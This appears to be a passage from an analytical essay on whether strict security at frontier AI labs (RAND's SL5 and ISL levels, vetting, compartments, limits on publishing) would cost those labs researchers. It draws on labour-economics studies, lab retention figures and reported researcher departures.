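The plan would restrict some researchers much more than others. Mechanistic interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, need direct access to the weights and would have to work through the enclaves. The draft bans interactive coding there, so they couldn't write a few lines, look at the result and try again. Much of their research aims to make models safer, so some of the people most worried about a stolen model might face the heaviest restrictions.

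The entire SL5 network, including the part meant for freer experiments, lies inside Red Zones. Only people in the top (fifth) tier may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including fourth-tier staff, needs a continuous escort from the top tier, and the lab logs everything the escorted person does. If 300 researchers worked there daily, the lab would have to put all of them through its most demanding vetting or find many escorts.

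That is hard to reconcile with Nevo's assurance that only small groups would face the strictest rules. The document describes the fifth tier as a role for custodians of the weights, so it was probably not meant to include most researchers. It is version 0.1, and its drafters have invited labs to suggest changes, but the current draft relaxes the rules for code much more successfully than the rules for people.

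SL5 is meant mainly for a lab that is close to automating AI research completely, with AI models designing and running many of the experiments. Such a lab might need fewer human researchers, so a wave of resignations would hurt it less and the talent argument would be weaker. But it might also depend more than ever on the few people who still understood the whole system, which could make the argument stronger.

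### Rules that exclude people

Nationality rules, like background checks, can exclude people who would gladly have stayed. RAND's studies do not include a ban on foreign staff in their outline lists of measures for SL3 to SL5 or ISL3 to ISL5. ISL5 could still lead to one indirectly, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for cleared personnel, or an equivalent check, for access to certain insights, and US government clearances generally go only to citizens.

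The SL5 draft proposes private vetting instead, but it expresses doubt that this is good enough against the most capable states and says that labs may need government help. It also doesn't settle how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard. One difficulty is that an American company may be unable to check records in another country. If labs use government clearances to solve both problems, many foreign researchers could lose access even though no one proposed excluding them.

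Government involvement could take a different form. Nevo's proposal for a national programme, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), would have federal cybersecurity and counterintelligence agencies develop screening for AI staff that balances security with efficient hiring. This screening might require exceptions to employment law, for which nuclear power regulation offers a precedent.

The number of people at risk of exclusion is uncertain. A lab researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of frontier researchers were foreign-born, but this was an estimate, and many people born abroad have become citizens. Suppose that a lab has 100 researchers and that 60 were born abroad, of whom 25 are now Americans. A rule that admitted only citizens would exclude 35 people. If 10 of these were Chinese nationals, a rule aimed at China would exclude 10, and individual vetting might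 exclude two or three. The share of foreign-born staff is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a particular rule. It is an even poorer guide to the number of Chinese nationals, who would be the most likely targets because the public warnings are mainly about China.

Excluding some researchers could also lead others to resign. A citizen who passes every check may still leave if the lab shuts out her closest collaborator, or if she thinks the rule is unjust.

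### Where the objection applies

A lab can't plausibly cite researchers' objections as a reason to delay guarded data centres or confidential computing. The same is probably true of caps on outgoing data, if the lab makes arrangements for the few people who need to move a lot of it. The talent argument has some force against rules that slow the work, but much less if the lab invests in good tools. It is most plausible against strict compartmentalisation, strict limits on publication and close supervision of researchers' private lives.

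A lab can't rely only on measures that researchers wouldn't mind. RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere, such as vulnerability to attackers who recruit employees. A hardware cap helps protect model weights from this threat because it limits a disloyal employee as much as an outside hacker. Protecting know-how requires compartments and vetting, the measures researchers have most reason to dislike.

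## What researchers give up in pay for freedom and mission

Premise 2 of the talent argument is about how researchers weigh strict conditions against what a lab offers them. Economists have measured similar preferences in other jobs by asking scientists how much money they would want in return for giving up the right to publish, and by studying how tech workers choose between higher pay and working from home. None of them asked AI researchers about security rules, so their results don't apply directly. But the results show that such preferences vary widely from person to person, and premise 2 depends on that variation as much as on the average.

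### The sum a strict lab has to beat

Suppose a researcher has offers from two labs that differ only in their security. Call the strict lab's extra pay D. Call the yearly money value she puts on the freedom she would lose F, and the value she puts on the strict lab's mission or its greater safety M. She accepts the strict lab's offer if

D > F − M

If F is $300,000 and M is $100,000, the strict lab has to pay her more than $200,000 extra. A colleague with the same F but an M of $400,000 would join the strict lab even for slightly less pay. M can also be negative, for instance if a researcher thinks the security mainly serves a government she distrusts. The lab has to pay her extra for that as well.

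F − M is one person's price, but employers may pay quite a different amount. In *The Price of Silence*, a 2011 study of young life scientists, Sauermann and Roach call the individual's price the "required wage premium" and reserve "compensating differential" for the premium that prevails in the job market.

Suppose 350 of 1,000 equally good scientists don't care whether they publish. If only 100 jobs forbid publishing, employers can fill them all from the 350 without paying a premium, even if the average scientist would want a large one. If 500 jobs forbid it, employers also have to attract 150 people who do care, and the premium rises until the last of them accepts. So a single strict lab might recruit more cheaply than the average researcher's preferences suggest, provided that enough good people don't mind the rules and the lab can find them.

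### Where the 20 per cent figure comes from

Comparing wages in jobs with and without a working condition often gives implausible estimates of how much pay workers would give up for it. *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (Mas and Pallais, 2017) made this comparison with American survey data. Workers who could choose when to start and finish earned about 6 per cent more than similar workers who couldn't, and those with irregular weekly schedules earned about 8 per cent less. If these differences were the price of the conditions, employers would be paying people extra to accept pleasant ones. The likelier explanation is that workers who are more capable in ways the survey data don't capture get both better pay and better conditions.

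Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided much of this problem by comparing job offers made to the same postdoctoral biologist. Employers that let researchers pursue and publish their own projects offered lower salaries, even when he left out academic jobs. The result depended on this comparison, because the most able biologists tend to attract good offers of every kind.

Stern's discount may understate how much the biologists valued this freedom. A firm whose scientists publish may learn about useful discoveries earlier and share some of the profit with its staff. That would raise salaries at open firms and hide part of the discount. But the discount also covers the freedom to choose one's research, so it doesn't measure the value of publishing alone.

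In a February 2026 *Nature* article, *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) wrote that industrial research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries "roughly 20% lower" than comparable jobs that prohibit it. The figure probably comes from Stern's paper. The article urges universities to compete for AI researchers by offering intellectual freedom and recognition instead of enormous salaries. It isn't about security, although Bruce Schneier is a well-known security specialist.

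The two men credit the 20 per cent figure to unnamed "studies", with a shortened web link. If the link leads to Stern, the figure describes biologists who were choosing jobs more than twenty years ago. In that case, it may still be a reasonable first guess for AI researchers, but it isn't a measurement of them, let alone of their attitude to security.

If open jobs pay 20 per cent less than closed ones, closed jobs pay 25 per cent more than open ones. On this figure, a lab that pays its researchers $2 million each and wants to stop them publishing would have to raise their pay to $2.5 million. Taking 20 per cent of their current pay would wrongly give a raise of $400,000 instead of $500,000.

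### Many scientists would give up publishing for nothing

An average pay discount of 20 per cent could conceal large differences between scientists. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014), a survey of more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about to enter the job market, found such differences in how much they valued being able to publish. Almost no salary would persuade some of them to give up publishing, while over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay.

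In their earlier survey, for *The Price of Silence*, they measured this by asking 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest pay they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in how much they could publish. The gap between a person's answers is that person's required premium. Some respondents seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

Sauermann and Roach (2011), in *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists*, also report on 1,400 life scientists, probably the same ones. Those who wanted careers in industry cared particularly little about publishing. They concluded that many applicants would not accept lower wages for the chance to publish, so a company that wants its scientists to publish may have to pay them extra.

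Scientists sort themselves by what they value before any employer chooses them. In *A taste for science?*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) surveyed over 400 PhD students about their career preferences. Those who leaned towards industry had a weaker "taste for science", which included the desire for independence, publishing and recognition by other scientists, and cared more about salary and access to resources.

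AI researchers who work for companies have made a similar choice, and at a frontier lab the resources include computing power that few other employers can match. This suggests that many of them would accept some loss of openness. But if OpenAI and Anthropic used a fairly open research culture to attract employees, as Reuters reported, some of their staff may have joined partly because of it, though the surveys can't show how many.

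Scientists also differ in why they want to publish. *The Price of Silence* reports that, other things being equal, those who publish mainly to get better jobs required a smaller premium than those who publish to advance knowledge. That makes sense, since a raise now can replace some of the money a good publication record would have brought later. A raise does much less to compensate someone who wants other scientists to use the result.

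### What workers pay for better conditions

Studies of ordinary working conditions are in some ways more relevant to security rules than studies of publishing are, because many of the rules govern where people work, which machines they use and who decides, and workers in many occupations have views about these things.

Mas and Pallais ran their main study while hiring telephone interviewers for a national call centre. They advertised in 68 metropolitan areas and asked about 7,000 applicants to choose between two jobs. One was a nine-to-five weekday office job. The other differed in a randomly chosen way, such as home working or a schedule set by the employer at short notice, and the researchers also randomly varied the gap in pay. They used the choices at each pay gap to work out how much applicants valued each arrangement. They also tested whether applicants were reading carefully, found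 that about a quarter were not, and corrected for it.

The average applicant would take an 8 per cent pay cut to be able to work from home, and a 20 per cent cut to avoid a schedule set at the employer's discretion. Most would give up no pay to set their own hours, though a minority would give up a lot. Almost 40 per cent would refuse a job with employer-set hours even if it paid 25 per cent more than an ordinary job. Mas and Pallais warn that the average valuation can differ greatly from that of the worker an employer has to persuade.

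The study also found that people disliked employer-set schedules mainly because they might have to work evenings and weekends. The unpredictability bothered them much less. An employer could therefore keep some control over the schedule, promise not to use it at weekends, and remove most of the objection. Labs may be able to adjust security rules in a similar way. If researchers hate a secure office mainly because their families can't reach them there, the lab could provide a staffed telephone line, which would cost much less than raising their pay.

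*Home Sweet Home* (Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia, 2025) studied 1,396 workers in the American tech sector, a group much closer to AI researchers than call-centre applicants are. Their average age was 32, the average job offer paid $239,000 a year in total, and popular employers included Google, Meta and Apple. The workers reported their real job offers and which one they took or expected to take.

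On average, these workers would give up about 25 per cent of their total pay for a job that was partly or fully remote rather than fully in-office. The estimate stayed between 24 and 30 per cent when Cullen and colleagues controlled for other features of the jobs, including the employer's reputation. It is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 10.5 to 40.7 per cent. In a later version with over 3,000 employees, they again found 25 per cent.

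Under the draft SL5 standard, work on the most protected network takes place in controlled rooms, so nobody could do it from home. For researchers who now work partly from home, Cullen's figure is a rough guide to what they would lose. Researchers who already come to the office every day would avoid most of that loss.

But the tech companies didn't seem to pay people more for coming into the office. Cullen and colleagues compared salaries within 4,352 groups of people who had the same employer, job title, location and level of experience. Remote jobs paid 1.1 per cent more than office jobs, though office jobs should have paid much more if employers had to compensate people for coming in. The economists suggest that employers may not have adjusted their pay yet, or may offer both remote work and higher pay to the people they most want.

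So employees can strongly dislike a working condition without their employer ever raising wages to make up for it. The employer may lose people instead. Cullen and colleagues cite other research in which working from home reduced resignations. A lab that looked only at its wage bill could therefore miss much of the harm caused by a security rule.

### What it might cost a lab

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab employs 1,000 researchers at an average of $2 million a year, and that on average they value lax conditions at 10 per cent of their pay. Compensating each of them with $200,000 would cost the lab $200 million a year.

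That is not a lot of money by the industry's standards. Sanders and Schneier mention a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years, so $200 million would pay for about three such researchers for a year. They also put the combined 2025 AI spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $380 billion. If 10 per cent is anywhere near right, a leading lab could afford to compensate its whole research staff.

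The percentage could easily be higher. If the researchers valued lax conditions as highly as Cullen's tech workers valued remote work, they would accept a 25.6 per cent pay cut to keep them. By the same calculation that turned the 20 per cent discount into a 25 per cent raise, they would need a raise of about 34 per cent to give up those conditions, which would cost nearly $690 million. The cost could also be much lower, since Nevo expects only small groups to face the strictest rules. If the rules applied to 200 of the 1,000 researchers, compensation at 10 per cent would cost $40 million.

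All these calculations treat the researchers as alike. Suppose instead, still with invented figures, that 400 of them don't mind the rules, 500 would want a $200,000 raise to accept them, and 100 would want $1 million. The average is still $200,000. Suppose also that each researcher has an otherwise equally good offer from a laxer lab, and stays if the raise makes up for the rules.

| What the lab offers | Yearly cost | Researchers who leave |
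|---|---|---|
| No raise | $0 | 600 |
| $200,000 for everyone | $180 million | 100 |
| Exactly what each person wants | $200 million | None |
| $1 million for everyone | $1 billion | None |

If the lab gives everyone a flat raise equal to the average price, it loses a tenth of its researchers. Keeping them too with a larger flat raise costs another $820 million, or $8.2 million for each additional person kept. Setting each person's raise individually is far cheaper, but the lab would have to know each person's price, and employees who don't mind the rules have a strong incentive to pretend they do.

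Bargaining with researchers individually could partly work. Cullen and colleagues found that tech companies already pay people quite different amounts for the same job, at the same level of experience and in the same place, so the practice wouldn't be unusual. A lab would probably still pay some people more than necessary and lose others by offering too little.

The example also assumes a harder situation than labs usually face. Few researchers have an equally good offer at any given time, so some of the 600 who mind the rules would stay without a raise.

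### Rich researchers and irreplaceable ones

A 10 per cent raise may mean little to a researcher who is already rich. With $30 million in the bank, she can buy nearly anything she wants without another $200,000. But she might give up half her pay or more for the freedom to discuss her work with a friend at dinner.

Some evidence suggests that people with higher incomes give up a larger share of pay for pleasant working conditions. Cullen and colleagues looked at a national survey in which the average respondent would take a 7 per cent pay cut to work remotely, compared with 15.8 per cent among respondents in information technology who earned over $150,000. The economists suggest that remote work may be partly a luxury good, something people spend a growing share of their income on as they get richer. But tech jobs may also be easier to do from home. The survey also can't show whether the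 trend continues up to the pay of top AI researchers, which is far above $150,000.

A researcher's wealth also makes a rival's higher pay less attractive. If she wouldn't stay for a large raise, she may not leave for one, so the rival has to win her with its freedom, research or colleagues. A strict lab could still keep her if it had better research or more computing power, but it would struggle to keep her if it had fallen behind.

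Premise 2 can also be true if only the most valuable researchers object, and the surveys support this version. In the 2014 survey, candidates who rated their own ability highly and those who had trained at top institutions put a higher price on publishing. They also expected higher pay whether or not they could publish. In the 2011 paper, Sauermann and Roach conclude that abler scientists cost no less than others to employ at a company that allows publishing, and cost more at one that restricts it.

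People with a strong taste for science may also do better work in industry. *Taste for Science, Academic Boundary Spanning and Inventive Performance of Scientists* links survey responses from industrial researchers with PhDs to their patents and publications. Researchers motivated by intellectual challenge, independence and contributing to society produced more novel and more influential patents. If AI research is similar, a lab that replaced everyone who minded strict rules with people who didn't could lose some of its best ideas.

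However, these findings describe tendencies across hundreds of people, and people who rate their own ability highly aren't necessarily able. The talent argument requires that a particular lab would lose enough of the few dozen people it could hardly do without, and surveys like these can't settle whether it would. The lab's managers could learn more by talking to those people individually. Exempting these key employees from security rules would rarely help, because they probably know the secrets most worth stealing.

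### People who would choose the strict lab

Some researchers want more security than they have, including the OpenAI employees who complained to their leaders about weak protection. For people like them, M may be larger than F. If so, a strict lab wouldn't have to pay them extra, but a lax rival might have to.

If 100 researchers at other labs were unhappy with weak security, a lab that became strict could recruit from them while losing some of its own staff. People who make the talent argument against strict security usually count only the departures. Their argument holds only if the people who would leave because of the rules are more numerous, or more valuable, than those who would join because of them. That may well be true, since complaining about weak security is easier than working under strict security, but it needs evidence.

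In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach draw a similar conclusion about secretive companies. These companies may not have to pay large premiums if they can attract scientists who care little about publishing. But more able scientists tended to care more about publishing, so the companies might end up with a weaker workforce.

A security-minded lab could partly escape this problem. Researchers who don't care about publishing may be less interested in science, but those who accept strict rules because they think a stolen model could do great harm may be as interested in their work as anyone. In the 2014 survey, scientists who wanted to contribute to society put a higher dollar value on being allowed to publish, presumably because they wanted others to benefit from their results. A researcher who thinks the results are dangerous might serve the same wish by keeping them secret. This is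 speculation, as none of these studies measured how much pay researchers would give up for a lab's mission.

Selection by taste also works slowly. A lab founded with strict rules can hire people who accept them from the start, but an existing lab that tightens its rules has staff hired under looser ones. The first year or two would probably be the worst, before the lab had replaced those who left with people who knew about the rules when they joined.

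### From publishing to phones and bank records

RAND's fourth level for know-how includes a review of what staff publish, so limits on publishing are part of strict security. The surveys apply most directly to this measure, but a researcher whose work no leading lab would let her publish loses nothing when her own lab adds a formal review.

The studies of publishing probably overstate how much extra pay researchers would want for accepting awkward rules about devices, networks and approvals. A scientist who can't publish loses a public record that could help her get her next job, whereas having to leave her phone in a locker is only a nuisance. For nuisances, the results on call-centre workers and tech workers are a better guide, though a rough one.

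Strict compartments seem closer to limits on publishing, and they may be worse, because a researcher in a small compartment loses her audience inside the company as well as outside it. She also loses some of the independence and intellectual challenge that strongly motivated scientists value. Stern's discount, which covered freedom in research as well as publication, may be the nearest estimate available, but it comes from people who could talk freely to their colleagues.

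None of this research measures how much pay people would give up to avoid handing over bank records or reporting foreign relatives. But Mas and Pallais found a long tail of workers who cared far more than most about something as ordinary as working hours, which makes it more plausible that such rules would barely bother most people and drive a few away.

The figures for different conditions can't be added up. If publishing is worth 20 per cent of pay and remote work 25 per cent, losing both wouldn't necessarily cost a lab 45 per cent, because the same people may care about both or about neither. Existing staff may also want more for losing these conditions than the surveys suggest. The PhD candidates and most of the tech workers were comparing possible jobs, and people often demand more to give up something they already have than they would have paid to get it.

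Labs could measure much of this themselves. When hiring for two similar teams, one with strict rules and one without, a lab could randomly vary the difference in pay and see which team candidates chose, much as Mas and Pallais did. Asking staff would be less reliable. Cullen and colleagues suspect that workers understate how much they value remote work, in case their employer uses the answer to cut their pay. Staff asked about a proposed security rule have a reason to exaggerate their objections, because threatening to resign might stop the rule from being adopted. An executive who has heard many such threats could sincerely believe the talent argument and still overestimate how many people would leave.

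## Why researchers leave one lab for another

AI researchers change jobs often, and their moves test premises 2 and 3 more directly than surveys about hypothetical jobs do. These moves support most of premise 3, that unhappy researchers can easily move to a laxer rival. They provide much less evidence about premise 2, that enough researchers would leave over strict rules, mainly because few AI researchers have yet worked under strict security.

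### How many people leave

The latest published retention rates comparing the main labs come from a May 2025 report by the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025). Each rate is the share of employees still at the company two years after joining. These employees joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

SignalFire took its data from public LinkedIn profiles, which people don't always keep up to date. Its retention rates cover employees in general, so a salesperson who quits lowers a lab's rate as much as a researcher does. The 64 per cent reported for Meta is the least useful figure because it covers the entire company. SignalFire gave no separate rate for Meta's AI division because the division has no LinkedIn listing of its own, but TechRepublic ranks the company-wide rate alongside the AI labs' rates.

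Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported newer figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Zeki leaves out managers, interns and non-technical staff, so its data fit the talent argument better. But it measures how many people a company hires for each one who leaves, rather than its retention rate.

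| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Yearly loss this implies | Technical hires per leaver (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 20% | 3 (2025) |

Zeki's ratio of hires to departures partly measures growth. If two labs of 1,000 researchers each lose 100, and one hires 2,200 while the other hires 200, their ratios are 22 to 1 and 2 to 1, though both lost a tenth of their staff. Zeki also estimates that technical headcount has grown by about 152 per cent a year at Anthropic and 97 per cent at OpenAI. If both grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI about 21. These rough estimates suggest that Anthropic keeps its staff better, and that its higher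 ratio isn't only due to faster growth.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. It doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the labs. If it simply counted moves, and OpenAI had four times as many engineers as Anthropic, an OpenAI engineer would have been only twice as likely to move to Anthropic as an Anthropic engineer was to move to OpenAI.

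All these labs hire more technical staff than they lose, even DeepMind, whose ratio of hires to departures was about 12 to 1 in the spring of 2023. Zeki reports that DeepMind suffered a net loss of expertise in language models and related systems, because these specialists made up 19.2 per cent of the past year's leavers but only 15.6 per cent of its recruits. But at two recruits per leaver, DeepMind would have gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. The recruits may be less experienced, though, and two new graduates can't replace someone who co-led a lab's main model.

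### What rivals offer

Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). By late 2026 there were also stories of huge offers to beginners. The investor Jason Calacanis claimed on a podcast that Anthropic had offered a new computer science graduate $40 million over four years, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *又一顶级华人研究员离职！人效比只有Anthropic一半，OpenAI后院起火*). This is gossip, and one such offer would be weak evidence about ordinary pay.

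Money has worked less well than these sums suggest. Several of the researchers Meta recruited at great expense soon left, according to Axios. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to match Meta's offers, which TechRepublic says makes Anthropic's 80 per cent retention more notable. But SignalFire published that figure before Meta made its best-known offers in the summer of 2025, so it can't show how well Anthropic resisted them. Zeki's ratio for 2025 is better evidence of that.

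Researchers told Axios that they also care about computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. A lab with strict security can offer as much computing power as any other lab, but influence and freedom would be harder to offer, because a researcher confined to one compartment has less say in the rest of the lab's work. Some researchers also worry that AI will soon do much of their job and weaken their bargaining position, which gives them a reason to take a good offer now.

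Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, shows that a lab may lose people without doing much wrong. It raised about $2 billion in 2025, but Andrew Tulloch left for Meta late that year, and Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI in a single week in January 2026. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the start-up's staff told Kahn and Goldman that people left mostly for money, though unclear product plans had also frustrated them. Kahn and Goldman suggested that the start-up might also have had too few chips.

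None of these explanations involves security, but a lab with few chips and shares that may never be worth anything would have little to offer researchers in return for putting up with strict security rules.

### The reasons people gave

The table lists ten moves from 2025 and 2026. A dash in the second column means the source quotes no reason from the person. The third column contains speculation by journalists or their contacts.

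Kahn's (2026) *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* discusses two of Google's best-known researchers, Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of its Gemini models, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins. Financial Express' *Nobel Laureate John Jumper quits DeepMind for Anthropic* includes their own departure announcements. The Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026) summarised New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left leading labs in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*.

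| Move | Reason the person gave | Press speculation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch, Thinking Machines to Meta, late 2025 | – | Pay | Kahn and Goldman |
| Barret Zoph, Thinking Machines to OpenAI, January 2026 | – (he and the start-up dispute how he came to leave) | Pay, product work | Kahn and Goldman |
| Luke Metz, Thinking Machines to OpenAI, January 2026 | – | Pay, computing power, product work | Kahn and Goldman |
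| Sam Schoenholz, Thinking Machines to OpenAI, January 2026 | – | Pay, computing power, product work | Kahn and Goldman |
| Noam Shazeer, Google to OpenAI, June 2026 | – (he praised his new colleagues) | Money, Google's bureaucracy | Kahn; Financial Express |
| John Jumper, Google DeepMind to Anthropic, June 2026 | – (he wanted time to recharge first) | Better opportunities in science | Kahn; Financial Express |
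| Lilian Weng, Thinking Machines to OpenAI, summer 2026 | Strain on her health as a co-founder; a more focused job | – | Axios |
| Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic, September 2026 | Fear of the models the lab would train next | – | 不懂经 |
| Yin Xi, left OpenAI, November 2026 | To explore new directions | Low morale, OpenAI's later stock-market listing | 凤凰网 |
| Wang Ruochen, left OpenAI and returned to China, November 2026 | – | A job at Tencent, unconfirmed | 凤凰网 |

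Only three of the ten gave a reason, and Yin's could mean almost anything. Nobody mentioned pay, which is what journalists suggest most often.

People who announce a new job have good reasons to say little about why they left. They may need their old colleagues again, and few would want to admit that they moved for money. Some may also have promised not to disparage their old lab, because labs may require that promise before letting leavers keep shares they have already earned, according to 不懂经. A researcher who left because she was tired of waiting for security approvals might just say that she wanted to move faster.

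A researcher's stated reason for leaving can be sincere but incomplete. Weng's explains why she gave up being a co-founder, but not why she chose OpenAI, where she reportedly went to work on using AI to improve AI. Kahn guessed that Jumper wouldn't have left DeepMind unless the scientific opportunity at Anthropic was better. His guess is better informed than most because he knows Jumper from several interviews.

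The names are also a poor sample. Ten people are fewer than one in 2,000 of those Zeki tracks, and they made the news because they were unusual. Famous researchers have the most offers and often the most money, so they can leave over things that others put up with. Newspapers don't report on an engineer who moves because the new office is nearer her children's school, or on someone who considers an offer and stays. A lab would need to know about both to predict how its staff would react to new rules.

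Researchers who resign on principle are an exception to the general silence, because they want the public to hear their reasons. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that several safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left their jobs within about a week in February 2026. Among the eight people in New York Magazine's article, some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and some thought that research on unemployment and social change would go better outside the labs. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic only four months before he resigned.

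People who resign because a lab is taking too many risks are unlikely to want weaker protection for its models, and some might have preferred a stricter lab. But researchers who object to military work might also object to a lab that lets intelligence agencies vet its staff.

### Has anyone left over security rules?

Apparently nobody has publicly said they left a frontier lab because its security was too strict. The closest example is Google DeepMind's tighter control of publications. This control resembles the review that RAND places at ISL4, but DeepMind's purpose was to keep its methods from competitors.

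In April 2025, the Financial Times cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists in reporting that the lab had tightened its rules on publishing research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind could hold papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategically sensitive, and others never appeared. One researcher called being unable to publish "a career killer", according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that DeepMind's hiring and retention worsened as the rules tightened, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions.

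The timing alone proves little, because Nolan's article gives DeepMind's ratio for the second quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2026 without showing whether the decline sped up after the new rules. Much else happened in those three years. The five current and former employees who spoke to Nolan about the recent departures blamed rivals' cash offers, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, poor morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. A separate Fortune report (2026) described delayed models and a public dispute with staff over defence contracts.

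The destinations also leave the role of publishing limits unclear. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. These competitors have commercial secrets too, so someone who mainly wanted to publish freely would have had more reason to choose a university. But a former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people hired before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". For them, the limits on publishing may have been one more sign that the job had changed.

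The lack of a public case of a researcher resigning over strict security is only weak evidence against the talent argument. Most labs seem to have been at about SL2 or SL3, and researchers can't resign over rules that their employer hasn't introduced. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives the talent argument a 50 per cent chance of being true. Because security has been lax, they would expect only a 20 per cent chance of at least one public case by now if the argument were true, and 5 per cent if it were false. Seeing no case should lower their confidence only to about 46 per cent.

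The lack of a reported case of researchers quitting over security is better evidence about the mild rules labs already have than about stricter ones. The existing rules don't seem to have provoked resignations large or angry enough to reach the press, though occasional quiet ones would go unnoticed. A lab therefore has little excuse for refusing a small further step because staff might leave. The evidence doesn't show how they would react to soundproofed rooms or limits on foreign travel.

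High mobility among researchers could make strict security rules either more or less damaging, and the recorded moves fit both possibilities. If many researchers think the leading labs are about equally good, an annoying rule could be enough to make some of them move. But if they choose mainly by pay, computing power and which lab seems to be winning, most rules would make little difference.

### What makes leaving cheap or expensive

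Premise 3 depends partly on where a lab's staff work. A non-compete clause is a promise not to join a competitor for some time after leaving an employer. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, bans these clauses, while British courts enforce them if they are reasonable and protect a legitimate business interest, according to TechSpot. Former employees of Google DeepMind, which is based in London, said it often barred people on important projects such as Gemini from joining rivals for six months, and senior researchers for a year. Some spend this time on "garden leave", on full pay without working.

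TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes how damaging a noncompete period can be for a researcher in such a fast-moving field. The lab pays for the delay but gets some security in return. If methods improve about threefold a year, as they did up to 2023, much of what a researcher remembers will be out of date by the time she starts her new job, though a very unusual idea could still be valuable.

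A San Francisco lab that tightened its rules couldn't hold people back with clauses like the British ones. The law would therefore probably have to change before a California lab could write Aschenbrenner's proposed limits on leaving into ordinary contracts. Even the British clauses only delay departures, and they may deter recruits who don't want to lose a year when they leave.

Shares can be more effective than contracts at keeping people at a lab. Labs pay much of their staff's income in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, gradually, and anyone who leaves early loses the unvested part. Suppose a researcher has $6 million in shares that will vest over the next two years, and that she would want an extra $200,000 a year to accept new security rules. She will probably stay two years and then leave if nothing else keeps her. A lab that saw few resignations in the first six months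 could conclude too soon that its staff didn't mind the rules.

A rival can overcome this by replacing the shares she would lose. Moving then costs her little, but the rival pays $6 million more than it otherwise would. Google and Meta have also sped up vesting for some AI researchers, in some cases letting them turn shares into cash within months. This makes a job offer more attractive but gives the researcher less reason to stay afterwards.

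A stock-market listing also changes employees' reasons to stay. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, states that its main class of shares had never had a public market. People had a strong reason to join before the listing and to stay for it. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November 2026 by selling shares at $83 each, and the shares closed their first day at $97.17. Once employees are free to sell, many will be rich enough to leave whenever they like. Anthropic's low staff losses before the listing may therefore be a poor guide to how many people would leave if it introduced strict security rules afterwards.

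By June 2026, OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, but Anthropic had filed first. 凤凰网 argues that doubts about when staff can cash in their shares could speed up the loss of important people. If that is right, a planned listing helps a lab keep its staff only as long as they believe it will happen.

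Some researchers stay for reasons outside their contracts. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch waited until Meta had launched its Muse models before leaving in September 2026, less than a year after he arrived. A lab that introduced strict security rules just after a major launch might lose more people than one that did so mid-project.

Some researchers leave to start their own companies rather than join a large rival. In August 2026 Google's long-time chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three colleagues left to found a start-up, Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game-playing system AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion in the first funding round for his own company. Researchers this famous can start a lab with whatever rules they like, so premise 3 is more plausible for them than for most of their colleagues.

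### What leavers take with them

Every departure also puts a lab's secrets at risk. A researcher who deletes every file and honours every agreement still remembers which experiments failed.

A leak can happen before anyone changes jobs. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal code names to get confidential information from job candidates. A court may reject the claim, but interviews are an obvious place for leaks because candidates want to show how much they know.

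Knowledge can also leave the country through ordinary job changes. Wang led the development of ChatGPT's voice feature before he reportedly returned to China, and nobody has accused him of taking anything. Any experienced engineer who moves takes general skills along, and these are hard to separate from an employer's secrets.

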